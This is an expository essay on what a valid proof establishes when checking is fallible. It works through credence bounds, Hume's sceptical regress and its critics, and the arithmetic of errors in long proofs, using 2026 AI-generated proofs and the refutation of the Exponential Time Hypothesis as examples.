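# Valid proof and certainty: what a deduction can establish when its checking is fallible

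## What does a valid proof guarantee, and to whom?

A deductive proof leads from statements already accepted to a new one, by steps that cannot lead from truth to falsehood. Philosophers have often taken proof as the model of certain knowledge. But a proof helps only someone who has followed it correctly, or who trusts somebody or something that has. People make mistakes in following proofs, and the computer programs that check them occasionally do too. In 1739 David Hume pressed the question of how much certainty remains when checking is fallible. The question became practical in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems were producing proofs faster than anyone could read them. On October 6 the AI company OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote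 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

### Validity, soundness and proof

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Three lines are enough for an example:

1. Every multiple of six is even.
2. 4,314 is a multiple of six.
3. So 4,314 is even.

A reader who has not done the division does not yet know whether line 2 is true, but can still see that line 3 follows from the other two. It would follow even if nobody had written the lines down, because validity is a relation between statements and does not depend on whether anyone has checked it. Most valid inferences are ones nobody has considered, since any set of premises has infinitely many consequences.

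A valid argument also does not need true premises. For example, "every odd number is prime" and "seven is odd" together imply that seven is prime. The first premise is false, but the conclusion happens to be true. If we replace seven with nine, the argument is still valid but its conclusion is false. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is always true.

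Longer reasoning needs a derivation, which is a finite sequence of statements in which each one is either a premise or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. The logician Stephen Kleene gives a stricter definition, quoted in CNRS's *Deduction*, in which a formal proof in propositional logic is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or comes from two earlier formulas by modus ponens, the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". Kleene keeps the word "proof" for derivations from axioms, which are assumptions with a permanent place in a theory, and uses "deduction" where the assumptions are only provisional. A mathematician who derives a result from an unproved hypothesis has proved only the conditional "if the hypothesis holds, so does the result".

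What follows logically from truths is true. This guarantee is simply the definition of validity, and the philosopher Heck (2011) knows of nobody who quite denies it. Heck adds that the derivation must contain no mistakes and the inferences it uses must be valid. Philosophers disagree about which inferences are valid. Some reject the step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B", hoping to escape the Liar paradox, which arises from a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. Others, worried by the paradox of the heap, have denied that a chain of valid steps is always valid as a whole, a response Heck considers desperate. Ordinary mathematics accepts both kinds of reasoning. Even people who agree entirely about logic still have to make sure that a derivation contains no mistakes. Checking it means going through the steps and judging them correct, and that judgement can be wrong.

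### Three things "certain" can mean

Certainty is sometimes just a feeling of having no doubts, and a person can have that feeling and still be wrong.

Philosophers more often use "certainty" to mean a kind of justification that leaves no room for error. Descartes thought deduction could supply it. In a work of 1628, he held that people can know many things that are not self-evident if they deduce them from principles known to be true by "a continuous and uninterrupted movement of thought", seeing each step clearly. This demanding standard applies to the thinker as much as to the argument.

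In probability theory, certainty is credence 1, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Someone with credence 1 in a statement should accept a bet on it at any odds, and under the usual rule for learning from evidence, no later discovery can lower that credence. A mathematician can feel no doubt about a published theorem and still refuse to stake a house against a dollar on it, in which case their credence is below 1.

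A valid derivation does not by itself give anyone certainty in any of these senses, since it may be unread. But it does relate a reader's credence in the conclusion to their credence in other things, precisely enough to calculate with.

### A floor under the conclusion

Let P stand for the claim that all the premises are true, D for the claim that the derivation is correct, and C for the conclusion. If P and D both hold, C is true. A coherent reasoner cannot believe a statement less strongly than something that guarantees it, so

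credence(C) ≥ credence(P and D).

Suppose a reader has credence 0.99 in the premises and 0.95 in the derivation. That leaves 0.01 for a false premise and 0.05 for a faulty derivation. In the worst case these two possibilities never occur together, so that they use up 0.06 between them, and 0.94 remains for the case in which everything is in order. In general,

credence(P and D) ≥ credence(P) + credence(D) − 1.

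The reader should believe the conclusion to degree at least 0.94, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent. If they are independent, the probability that neither occurs is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. If a false premise occurs only together with a faulty derivation, it is 0.95. Longer derivations usually deserve a lower figure for D, since there are more places for a slip.

(There is something odd about the 0.95. Whether a given derivation is correct is a question of logic, and textbook probability theory allows such questions only the values 0 and 1. The figure measures how far the reader can be trusted to have answered the question correctly.)

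The inequality gives only a floor because a theorem can be true though its proof is wrong. The full sum is

credence(C) = credence(P and D) + credence(C, if P or D fails) × credence(P or D fails).

A reader who has a credence of 0.94 that the proof is valid, and would give the theorem an even chance if it were not, should have a credence of 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.97 in the theorem. That credence would be as low as 0.94 only if the reader were convinced that the theorem must be false if the proof is invalid, and there is rarely any reason to think that.

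Something like this happened with a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It implies, roughly, that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data by looking up enormously fewer bits than a classical computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be fallacious. An AI proved the conjecture in 2026. Anyone who had trusted the 2019 attempt therefore believed something true because of a flawed proof, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from the flaw that the conjecture was false.

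The inequality also partly answers the question "to whom?". Validity is the same for everybody, but the credences on the right-hand side belong to a particular person at a particular time, so a proof justifies confidence in its conclusion only to the extent that the person has grounds for trusting the proof. Among OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards such a proof, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof has a Lean certificate, so a reader who trusts Lean has good grounds for a high credence in D without following the argument. In the first days those were nearly the only grounds anybody had, and Descartes would not have counted them as deduction.

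### Where mistakes get in

A mistake can enter through a premise, a step, the reader's memory of earlier steps, the checking tool, or the reading of the conclusion.

Readers sometimes miss a faulty step, which is the familiar way for checking to fail. "If it rains, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it is raining" looks enough like modus ponens to get past a tired reader, but a garden hose would explain the wet grass just as well. Memory is a less obvious source of error. Nobody can hold a long derivation in mind at once, so by step 200 Descartes's uninterrupted movement of thought has been broken, and the reader relies on remembering what step 12 established and on having checked it properly.

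A tool takes over much of this work, but the tool itself may be faulty. In 2026 Claude, an Anthropic model, proved Valiant's conjecture that no efficient arithmetic procedure computes the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Anthropic published a Lean version of the proof. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, it also documented a check with nanoda, a program written independently of Lean. A fault in one checker is unlikely to be in the other as well.

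Neither program protects against a misreading of the conclusion. Lean establishes the statements in its own files, which may not match the sentences of the accompanying paper. Misreadings also happen in plain English. One of the year's best-known theorems gives an algorithm for a famous logic problem, 3-SAT, that beats every exponential rate once the input is large enough. A reader could easily take this to mean that computers now solve such problems faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design give no gain below about 2^6000 variables, a number with some 1,800 digits, in a model that keeps only the main terms. The reader would therefore be wrong about computers even though the theorem is true. The inequality above gives a lower bound for C only as the derivation states it, not for whatever a reader takes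 C to mean.

### A premise that failed

The same theorem shows what happens when the mistake is in a premise. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers up to three alternatives. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. If ETH is true, a better algorithm might have a smaller constant in the exponent, but its running time would still be exponential.

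Nobody ever proved ETH. People believed it because many researchers had looked for a faster method without success and because it seemed right, according to notes from two years earlier that Bill Gasarch reproduces in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Hundreds of studies still relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), though one leading researcher, Ryan Williams, had long doubted it in public.

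On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that ETH is false. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n log log n / √log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Since log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c > 0. Anthropic published its own refutation. Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary refutation of 18 pages.

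The studies that relied on ETH had mostly proved conditionals of the form "if ETH is true, then no algorithm solves problem X faster than such-and-such". Those conditionals are still theorems and their derivations are still valid, but they no longer support the "then" part. Suppose two readers were both 0.99 sure of one of these derivations, but a believer gave ETH a probability of 0.9 and a sceptic gave it 0.3. The floor on their confidence that problem X is hard was 0.89 for the believer and 0.29 for the sceptic. After October it was 0 for both. A floor of 0 is not evidence that the problem is easy. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow made the same point in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), writing that the failure of ETH does not make its implications false. It does refute any hypothesis that implies ETH, including the stronger hypothesis SETH.

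Some of the conclusions that rested on ETH have since turned out to be false. Cluster Editing asks whether at most k additions and deletions of links can turn a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Two teams had proved that, unless ETH fails, no algorithm for it has a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially in k. This seemed to refute an earlier conjecture, by Cao and Chen, that such an algorithm exists. The failure of ETH reopened the question but did not settle it, because the obvious way of rewriting Cluster Editing as a 3-SAT formula makes the formula too long for the new algorithm to help. Firbas and Sorge (2026), in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*, found a translation that produces shorter formulas and proved Cao and Chen right. One of the old derivations is still useful. It turns 3-SAT formulas into Cluster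 Editing problems of proportional size, so an algorithm for Cluster Editing whose exponent grew more slowly than that of the best known 3-SAT algorithm, constant factors aside, would yield a faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

No such extra work was needed where researchers had proved an equivalence. Gasarch describes 15 to 20 problems tied to 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Either all of them have algorithms substantially faster than n² steps or none do, and for years people took this to mean that none did. Then Anthropic found an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps, so the same theorem now gives such algorithms for all the problems.

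Other conclusions still hold in a slightly weaker form under a different assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms whose exponent is n to some fixed power below 1, and the new algorithms are not that fast. For 3-SAT formulas whose structure can be drawn on a flat page without crossings, ETH had ruled out any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis rules out an exponent of n to any fixed power below one half, which is nearly as much. ETH implies the Satisfiability Hypothesis, so the older hypothesis was always at least as credible, but it too is unproved. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which relies on an equivalent assumption, includes a warning that computer scientists disagree about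 whether that assumption is reasonable.

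## Does doubt about one's own reasoning destroy all belief, as Hume argued?

To estimate the probability that a derivation is correct, a reader has to estimate how reliable their own checking is. That estimate takes more reasoning, which can also go wrong. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that anyone who kept applying this doubt to each new estimate would end up believing nothing.

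Hume's argument has two parts, which Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, calls the Uncertainty Argument and the Regress Argument. The first is meant to show that nobody has a right to certainty, even in arithmetic. It is a much better argument than the second, which is meant to show that nobody has a right to any belief.

### From knowledge to probability

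Hume grants that the rules of a science like arithmetic are "certain and infallible", but people make mistakes in applying them. He argues that anyone who finishes a calculation should therefore make a second judgement, about how well they calculate, based on their past successes and mistakes. How much they should doubt the result depends on that record and on how intricate the question is. Since everybody has made mistakes, "all knowledge degenerates into probability". By "knowledge" Hume means the kind of certainty Descartes expected from deduction.

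Hume supports this with the habits of careful people. He says no mathematician fully trusts a new proof on first finding it. Confidence grows with each rereading, grows more when friends approve, and is highest when the whole learned world agrees. If the proof had given certainty at once, rereading and approval could not have increased confidence. Merchants also don't rely only on their bookkeepers' skill, but lay out their accounts in a way that gives extra security (Hume is probably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, where two totals have to agree).

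These examples involve new or long pieces of reasoning, and someone might reply that adding two and three is different. Hume's answer starts from a column of figures so long that nobody would claim to add it with certainty. If we remove one number at a time until only two are left, nobody can say at any point that the sum has just changed from probable to certain. Hume holds that certainty is either entirely present or entirely absent, so it can't appear gradually either. He adds that if any single addition were certain, then every one would be, and so would the total. He stops just short of calling it certain that a whole can't differ from its parts, because that is a piece of reasoning too.

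Millican tests the general point with an example about insurance. Someone solves a quadratic equation and finds that the only positive solution is 16. A mistake will cost them $1,000, and an insurer offers to cover the loss. They have solved many such equations before, with all their usual checks, and got 95% right, so it makes sense for them to pay up to 0.05 × $1,000 = $50. Someone with credence 1 in the answer would pay nothing, which would be unreasonable given that record. The quadratic formula is infallible, but the person may have misapplied it.

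It is less clear that the argument covers *all* knowledge. Robert Fogelin thought that judgements people see to be true at once, without calculating, are obviously exempt. Other Hume scholars dispute this, and Meeker and Poston have defended Hume's argument from the column of figures. Millican leaves the question open. The argument from the column does not seem to settle it, because being unable to find the exact point where certainty begins doesn't show that it never begins. Hume's claim that if any single addition is certain, all of them are, is also doubtful. If the total is uncertain, something in the process must be uncertain, but that could be the carrying or keeping one's place in the column, and adding two and three involves neither. Whether obvious judgements are exempt hardly matters for proofs of any length, because following them always involves more than seeing one obvious truth.

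Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), complained that Hume used "probability" in a private sense. Philosophers contrasted probability with demonstration and ordinary people contrasted it with certainty, but Hume contrasted it with infallibility, "which no man claims". Reid held that a real demonstration remains one whatever anybody thinks of it, and that an attempted demonstration with one false step is no proof at all, not a probable argument. In *Reasoning* (2006), Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of the same essay, Reid also objects that people discovered the "infallible" rules with the same faculties Hume calls fallible.

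Reid is right that validity does not come in degrees. But Hume can accept this, because his doubt is about the person using the proof. The insurance is worth $50 whatever we call that doubt. If the rules are also open to question, that only adds to the doubt. Reid says that if Hume merely means we should hold our opinions modestly, nobody disagrees.

### From probability to nothing

In the insurance example, the solver judged that x is 16, and then that they get such equations right 95% of the time. The second judgement is fallible too. According to Hume, reason obliges us to estimate how reliable that judgement is, then to estimate the reliability of that estimate, and so on in an infinite regress. He says each new judgement, even a favourable one, weakens the original belief because the new judgement is only probable. He argues that nothing finite can survive being reduced infinitely many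 times, so the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

Extinction here means having no opinion, whereas a credence of 0 would mean being convinced that x isn't 16. Millican points out that Hume seems to measure evidence on a different scale, as (p − n)/(p + n), where p is the number of favourable instances and n the number of unfavourable ones. On this scale, 95 successes and 5 failures give 0.9, and an even split gives 0. Hume's zero therefore corresponds to a modern credence of 0.5.

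Hume's argument has had a bad reputation. Owen (2015), in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, quotes David Stove's description of it as "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", and calls the remark extreme but not untypical. Stove had made much the same criticism in 1965 without identifying a formal mistake. Reid's reply, written nearly two centuries earlier, is more useful.

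Reid first accuses Hume of counting one doubt twice. Hume distinguishes uncertainty in the subject from uncertainty in the faculty that judges it. With a theorem of Euclid, there is no uncertainty in the subject. The only doubt is whether the reader has made a mistake, and a careful reader has already allowed for that.

Reid also denies that a favourable second judgement must weaken the first. If we look into the character of a witness and find nothing against them, we trust their testimony more. Millican makes a related point in his *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*: an estimate of one's own reliability may be wrong, but why assume that it is too high? Suppose the solver decides that their true success rate might be 92% or 98%, with equal probability. Their credence in the answer should then be

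0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.95,

which is what it was before, and the insurance is still worth $50. Doubt about an estimate changes the credence only if there is some reason to think the estimate is off in a particular direction. There may be one, since people are often overconfident. But then the solver should correct for overconfidence, and once they have done so they have no reason to expect the next correction to be downward as well.

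Some of Hume's defenders reply that the estimate spreads out rather than falling, until its range is too wide to be informative. Millican answers that Hume takes belief always to have a definite strength, and that nobody has worked out this defence in detail.

Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, avoids the problem in another way, by reading the regress as a series of checks rather than estimates of estimates. I check my calculation, then worry that I made a mistake in checking and check the check, and so on. The regress doesn't depend on numerical estimates, so it doesn't matter if such estimates would be too high or too low. Each check is evidence for the one before, and weakness anywhere in the chain is supposed to undermine everything that depends on it. Ressler leaves open whether belief would really fall to nothing.

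### What infinitely many doubts add up to

Suppose that there really are infinitely many doubts and that each one takes something away. Let e_k be the fraction that the k-th doubt removes from whatever is left. After n doubts the surviving fraction is

(1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n).

If the first doubt removes 5% of a belief, the second 2.5% of what remains, the third 1.25% of what remains after that, and so on, the percentages add up to 10. Together the doubts therefore remove at most 10% of the original belief, and about 90.3% of it is left. More generally, if the kth doubt removes a fraction e_k of the remaining belief, the fraction left after n doubts is the product (1 − e_1)…(1 − e_n). As long as no single doubt removes everything, this product has a positive limit exactly when the e_k have a finite sum. If the sum is finite, the doubts from some point on add up to less than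 1, so they can't remove all of what the earlier ones left. If the sum is infinite, the product goes to zero, because 1 − x is never greater than exp(−x), which makes the product at most exp(−(e_1 + … + e_n)).

Belief can shrink toward zero even if each doubt is smaller than the last. If successive doubts remove 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the remaining belief, the fraction left after n doubts is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero.

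Reid saw the main point, that endless reductions in confidence can add up to a limited loss. He compared Hume's argument to the ancient puzzle in which Achilles can never overtake an old man who starts 1,000 paces ahead and walks at half his speed. Achilles has to cover 1,000 paces, then 500, then 250, and so on without end, but the whole distance is only 2,000 paces.

Hume has a decent answer to this. Fogelin suggests that Hume needs only some minimum chance of error, however small, that applies at every level. The chances of error then have an infinite sum, and the product of the probabilities of being right goes to zero. Millican finds this reasonable, since nobody could be nearly certain of judgements several levels up. So Hume's argument would be fairly strong if multiplying these probabilities were correct.

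Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, argue that it is the wrong thing to do. They find two ways of reconstructing the regress, and only one of them obeys the laws of probability. In a simplified version, let A be the claim that the answer is right, B the claim that the calculation deserves trust, C the claim that the assessment behind B deserves trust, and so on upwards. Write credence(A | B) for the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. The usual reconstruction, which Peijnenburg and Atkinson find in Popkin, Quine and others, sets

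credence(A) = credence(A | B) × credence(B),

then breaks up credence(B) in the same way using C, and carries on. But the right-hand side is the probability that the answer is right *and* the calculation deserves trust. An answer can also be right by luck, for example because two slips cancel out. The rule of total probability includes that case:

credence(A) = credence(A | B) × credence(B) + credence(A | not B) × credence(not B).

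The second term kept a true theorem believable when its proof might be wrong. Quine objected to Hume that an infinite product of numbers below 1 can be positive. That is true, but it does not correct the faulty formula.

The extra term makes a large difference. Suppose that at every level the first conditional credence is 0.99 and the second is 0.04. If p is the credence at one level, the credence at the level below is

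0.99p + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.95p.

This leaves p unchanged when 0.05p = 0.04, that is, when p = 0.8. At any other value, each step down the chain shrinks the distance from 0.8 by 5%. So someone who allows for n levels of doubt and fully trusts the top one will have credence 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95^n in the answer.

| Levels of doubt | Multiplying only | With the chance of being right anyway |
|---|---|---|
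| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.815 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.801 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.800 |

Starting with complete distrust at the top gives the same limit, approached from below. So the influence of the remote doubts shrinks to nothing, whereas Hume thought the belief would. In one of Peijnenburg and Atkinson's examples, the credence rises from 0.5 towards 0.6 as levels are added.

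This bears on a long dispute between C. I. Lewis, who held that every probability statement presupposes a certainty, and Hans Reichenbach, who denied it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Probabilistic Regress*, side with Reichenbach because a chain like this one yields a definite value without any certainty at the top. They also find an exceptional class of vicious chains, in which the conditional credences approach certainty so fast that the remote levels never lose their influence.

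Even 0.8 is probably too low. For the equation itself, 0.04 is a plausible figure, since a botched calculation seldom gives the right root. One level up, 0.04 is the chance that the calculation deserves trust if the solver's assessment of their own reliability is untrustworthy. That seems too low, because people can judge their own arithmetic badly and still be good at it. If we replace 0.04 by 0.9 at every level above the first, the credence that the calculation deserves trust tends to 0.989, and the credence in the answer tends to 0.98.

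Hume's conclusion does follow with other figures. Suppose a long line of people pass on a "yes" or a "no", and each gets it right 99 times in 100 and otherwise reverses it. The conditional credences are now 0.99 and 0.01, and the limit is 0.5, so in a long enough line the last person's message tells us almost nothing. Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of a chain of testimony like this. But for self-doubt to work the same way, a bad assessment of one's reliability would have to be as strong a sign of failure as a good one is of success, and there is no reason to believe that.

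### Does reason require the regress?

Millican thinks attempts like Peijnenburg and Atkinson's miss the more basic problem. Their formulas are correct, but using them requires conditional probabilities at every level, which nobody has. The formulas also don't explain why moving up the levels should improve anyone's judgement. This seems right, but the calculation still works as a reply to Hume, because it shows that belief could survive even if we did have to move up the levels.

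William Morris defends Hume's demand for further assessments by saying that stopping at the first would be "sheer dogmatism" unless somebody can show that such assessments are infallible. Millican replies by returning to the equation. The offer of insurance gives the solver a reason to work out their success rate, which they can find from their records. If they doubt the figure of 95%, they should count again. A third level of assessment makes sense only in an unusual case, such as when they have estimated their reliability many times before and later feedback showed the estimates to be three points too high. They should then lower 95% to 92%, which makes the insurance worth $80, but they should still answer 16. A fourth level would need a record of how well they assess their assessments, which nobody keeps.

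If Morris said that having no record is itself a reason for doubt, that doubt would have no known direction, so it would leave the credence where it was, as in the example of 92% and 98%. Hume's position also fits poorly with his initial advice to judge our reasoning by its track record. Piling doubt on doubt has a very bad record, since it would make people give up answers that are right 95% of the time.

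Reid advised anyone who suspects a mistake to re-examine the original evidence "carefully and coolly". He thought one such review should count for more than an infinite series of estimates. He conceded to the sceptic that no argument can prove our faculties trustworthy, because we would have to use them to follow it. Modern philosophers have used self-doubt more narrowly, as an objection to closure, the principle that competent deduction from what one knows yields more knowledge.

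The regress does not appear in Hume's later work. In his *Enquiry* of 1748, he recommends advancing by careful steps and reviewing conclusions often, which is close to Reid's advice. Millican plausibly conjectures that Hume had seen the flaw, probably when he looked for an example and couldn't find one.

### Why people go on believing

In 1739 Hume said he could find no mistake in the regress, but he did not expect it to convince anybody. Nature, he wrote, has determined us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel". He wanted the argument as evidence for a theory of belief. If believing were purely a matter of weighing reasons, the regress would have destroyed every belief by now. It hasn't, so belief must be something more like a feeling: a forceful, lively way of conceiving an idea, which custom produces and reflection cannot remove. (As Millican observes, this inference works only if reason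 really does require the regress.)

Hume himself raises the puzzle that this leaves. The doubts come from the same mind as the belief and rest on the same principles, so they ought to have the same force. He answers that thinking about them is too much of a strain. After the first and second judgements the action of the mind becomes "forc'd and unnatural", the ideas grow faint, and the reasoning stops affecting what we believe even if we can still follow it. He compares this to a tragic poet who makes his heroes very witty in their misfortunes. The effort of following the wit prevents the audience from being moved. Hume may well be right about the strain, which sets in after the second judgement, at about the point where the person buying insurance has no more records to consult.

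## How fast do small errors add up, and what offsets them?

Hume's regress accumulated doubts about a single judgement. A long proof raises a simpler problem because it contains many judgements, any of which could be wrong. A reader who is right about 999 of every 1,000 steps can still be more likely than not to have accepted a mistake in a long proof.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Let e be the step error rate, the probability that a step is wrong although the reader has judged it correct, and let n be the number of steps. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability that the whole chain is free of them is

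(1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001, the chance of a flawless chain is 0.905 for 100 steps, 0.819 for 200 and just under one half for 693. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, round 693 to 700 and find it paradoxical that proofs, which are supposed to be the best-justified beliefs people have, offer more places for a mistake the more explicit they are. For small e the chance is close to exp(−ne), so it falls to one half at about 0.69/e steps. Someone who makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can therefore follow a proof ten times as long with the same confidence.

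Independence is a strong assumption, but there is an upper limit on the risk that doesn't need it. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

probability of at least one error ≤ n × e.

The lower limit on a conclusion's probability rested on the same rule, which adds up the chances of error. If each step has a 0.001 chance of error, the rule limits the chance of at least one error in 200 steps to 0.2, only slightly above the 0.181 that independence gives. For 700 steps the limit is 0.7, compared with 0.504 under independence. From 1,000 steps on, the limit is useless because it is 1 or more, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway.

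Both formulas depend on what counts as a step. Viteri and DeDeo's network for the Greek text of Euclid's *Elements* has 475 claims, and their network for a computer-checked version has 174,597. At one error per thousand claims, the probability of having no errors would be 0.62 for the Greek text and about 1 in 10^76 for the computer-checked version. The second figure is absurd, because the machine's steps are much smaller and nobody makes mistakes that often on steps that small. An error rate therefore means little unless we also know the size of the steps.

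### Where the formula misleads

Errors tend to cluster. A reader who misunderstands a definition will probably misjudge every step that uses it. The average number of errors per proof is n × e whether or not they cluster, so

probability of at least one error = (n × e) / m,

where m is the average number of errors in the proofs that have any. A 700-step proof has 0.7 errors on average when e = 0.001. If faulty proofs contain seven errors each, only one proof in ten is faulty, whereas independence would make it about one in two. (The same reader will have trouble finding those errors, though, having misunderstood the definition in the first place.)

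Many errors also do no lasting damage. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, distinguishes proofs with repairable mistakes, which should be corrected, from proofs beyond repair, which should be rejected. Suppose that only one error in 20 is fatal. The rate of fatal errors is then 0.00005 per step, and a 700-step proof contains one with probability 0.034, even if errors are independent. A reader who would still give the theorem an even chance if its proof failed should have credence 0.966 + 0.5 × 0.034 = 0.983 in it. This is well above one half, even though the reader makes mistakes just as often as before.

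The figures of one in 20 and e = 0.001 are both invented, although the second may not be far off. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compiled a very small sample suggesting that about a third of published mathematics papers contain an incorrect theorem or proof. If a typical paper had 400 steps, that would mean a step error rate of about 0.001.

A paper also inherits errors from the papers it cites, so the full chain of reasoning behind a result is often much longer than the printed proof. Cook reports the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's explanation of why this does so little harm, which is that most papers are "leaves" that nobody builds on, and the results people reuse are mostly lemmas whose proofs are transparent once known. If Zeilberger is right, errors are rarest in the results that would spread them furthest.

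### Checking again

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given evidence, shows how much the rereadings Hume described should increase a mathematician's confidence.

Suppose a reader has credence 0.90 that a proof is correct, and a check catches 80% of faulty proofs and never rejects a correct one. Out of 1,000 such proofs, 900 are correct and all of them pass. Of the 100 faulty ones, 20 pass. So a proof that has passed is correct with probability 900/920, or about 0.978. A second, independent check passes 4 of the remaining 20 faulty proofs, which raises the probability to 900/904, or about 0.996. The reader's odds start at 9 to 1, and each independent pass multiplies them by 5.

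If the second check misses the same errors as the first, all 20 faulty proofs pass again and the probability stays at 0.978.

Most pairs of checks are somewhere in between. Suppose that 10 of the 100 faulty proofs have an error that nobody trained in the field would notice, perhaps because the standard textbook contains the same error. Each reader still catches 80 of the 100, but all 80 are among the other 90. If the readers are independent apart from this shared blind spot, the probabilities are as follows.

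| Checks passed | Fully independent | Shared blind spot | Same errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| 10 | above 0.9999999 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

If readers share a blind spot, the probability that the proof is valid never rises above 900/910, or about 0.989, however many of them approve it. Two fully independent checks raise it higher than a thousand such readers would, so after the first couple of readers it is usually worth looking for a different kind of check.

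Shipman (1997), in *Conclusion on Conclusiveness*, gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it with the help of computer output too long for anyone to reasonably check by hand. A cosmic ray might have altered the computer's memory during the run. Running the program again would probably expose that error, but it would repeat any mistake in the program itself. To address that risk, people wrote their own programs independently, though separately written checkers can share a fault.

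We can estimate how many errors two checkers have both missed. Plus Magazine's *Independence Day* (2003) uses the example of two examiners proofreading a thesis. If they work independently and find A and B errors, with C in common, the total is about AB/C. When A is 20, B is 15 and C is 10, the estimate is 30. The examiners have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. But the method assumes the examiners are independent, which is in doubt. If the thesis also contains 30 subtle errors that neither examiner could see, the estimate is still 30 but the true total is 60.

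The calculation so far has assumed that a check never rejects a correct proof. Suppose instead that it rejects 5% of correct proofs. A proof that passes then has a 0.977 probability of being correct, almost the same as before. But out of 1,000 proofs, the check rejects 45 correct ones and 80 faulty ones, so a rejected proof still has a 0.36 probability of being correct.

### Two routes to one theorem

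Mathematicians can look for a second argument instead of checking the first one twice. At an error rate of e = 0.001 per step, a chain of 200 steps contains an error with probability 0.18. If we divide the same 200 steps into two separate arguments of 100 steps, each contains an error with probability 0.095. If the errors are independent, both arguments contain one with probability 0.095², or about 0.009. This reduces the risk by a factor of 20 without any improvement in the reader's accuracy.

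The gain is smaller if the routes overlap. Suppose both arguments begin with the same 20-step lemma and then have 80 steps of their own. The lemma fails with probability 0.020. If it holds, the probability that both remainders fail is 0.006. The total risk is about 0.026, nearly three times the risk for separate routes, and most of it comes from the lemma.

The Riemann mapping theorem, a central result in complex analysis, has several proofs. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, recounts that Riemann's own proof of 1851 used hypotheses that fail in some cases. Carathéodory gave the first correct proof in 1912, and other mathematicians later found simpler ones. Finding a mistake in one of these proofs now would be no reason to give up the theorem.

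### Confidence in a network of claims

Within a single proof, too, later steps repeatedly refer back to earlier ones, so many paths may connect two claims. Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo simulated how this affects a reader's confidence. Their fullest account is *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), which the journal *Cognition* published in revised form in 2022.

They turn a proof into a network whose nodes are claims, with a link wherever the justification of one claim relies on another. A simulated reader either believes or disbelieves each claim, and repeatedly reconsiders each one in light of its neighbours, which are the claims that support it and the claims that rest on it. If the reader's belief about a claim differs from their belief about most of its neighbours, they change it. Otherwise they change it with a probability that falls as more neighbours match the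 present belief. For example, if a claim has two premises and two consequences, and the reader believes one premise and one consequence, the neighbours are evenly split and the reader switches with probability one half. The degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of the time that the reader believes it.

The lower the step error rate, the stronger the links. At an error rate of 0.1, each neighbour that the reader believes multiplies the odds on a claim by 9, and at 0.01 it multiplies them by 99. Three believed neighbours at an error rate of 0.1 multiply the odds by 729, so the reader can be much surer of a claim than of any single link to it.

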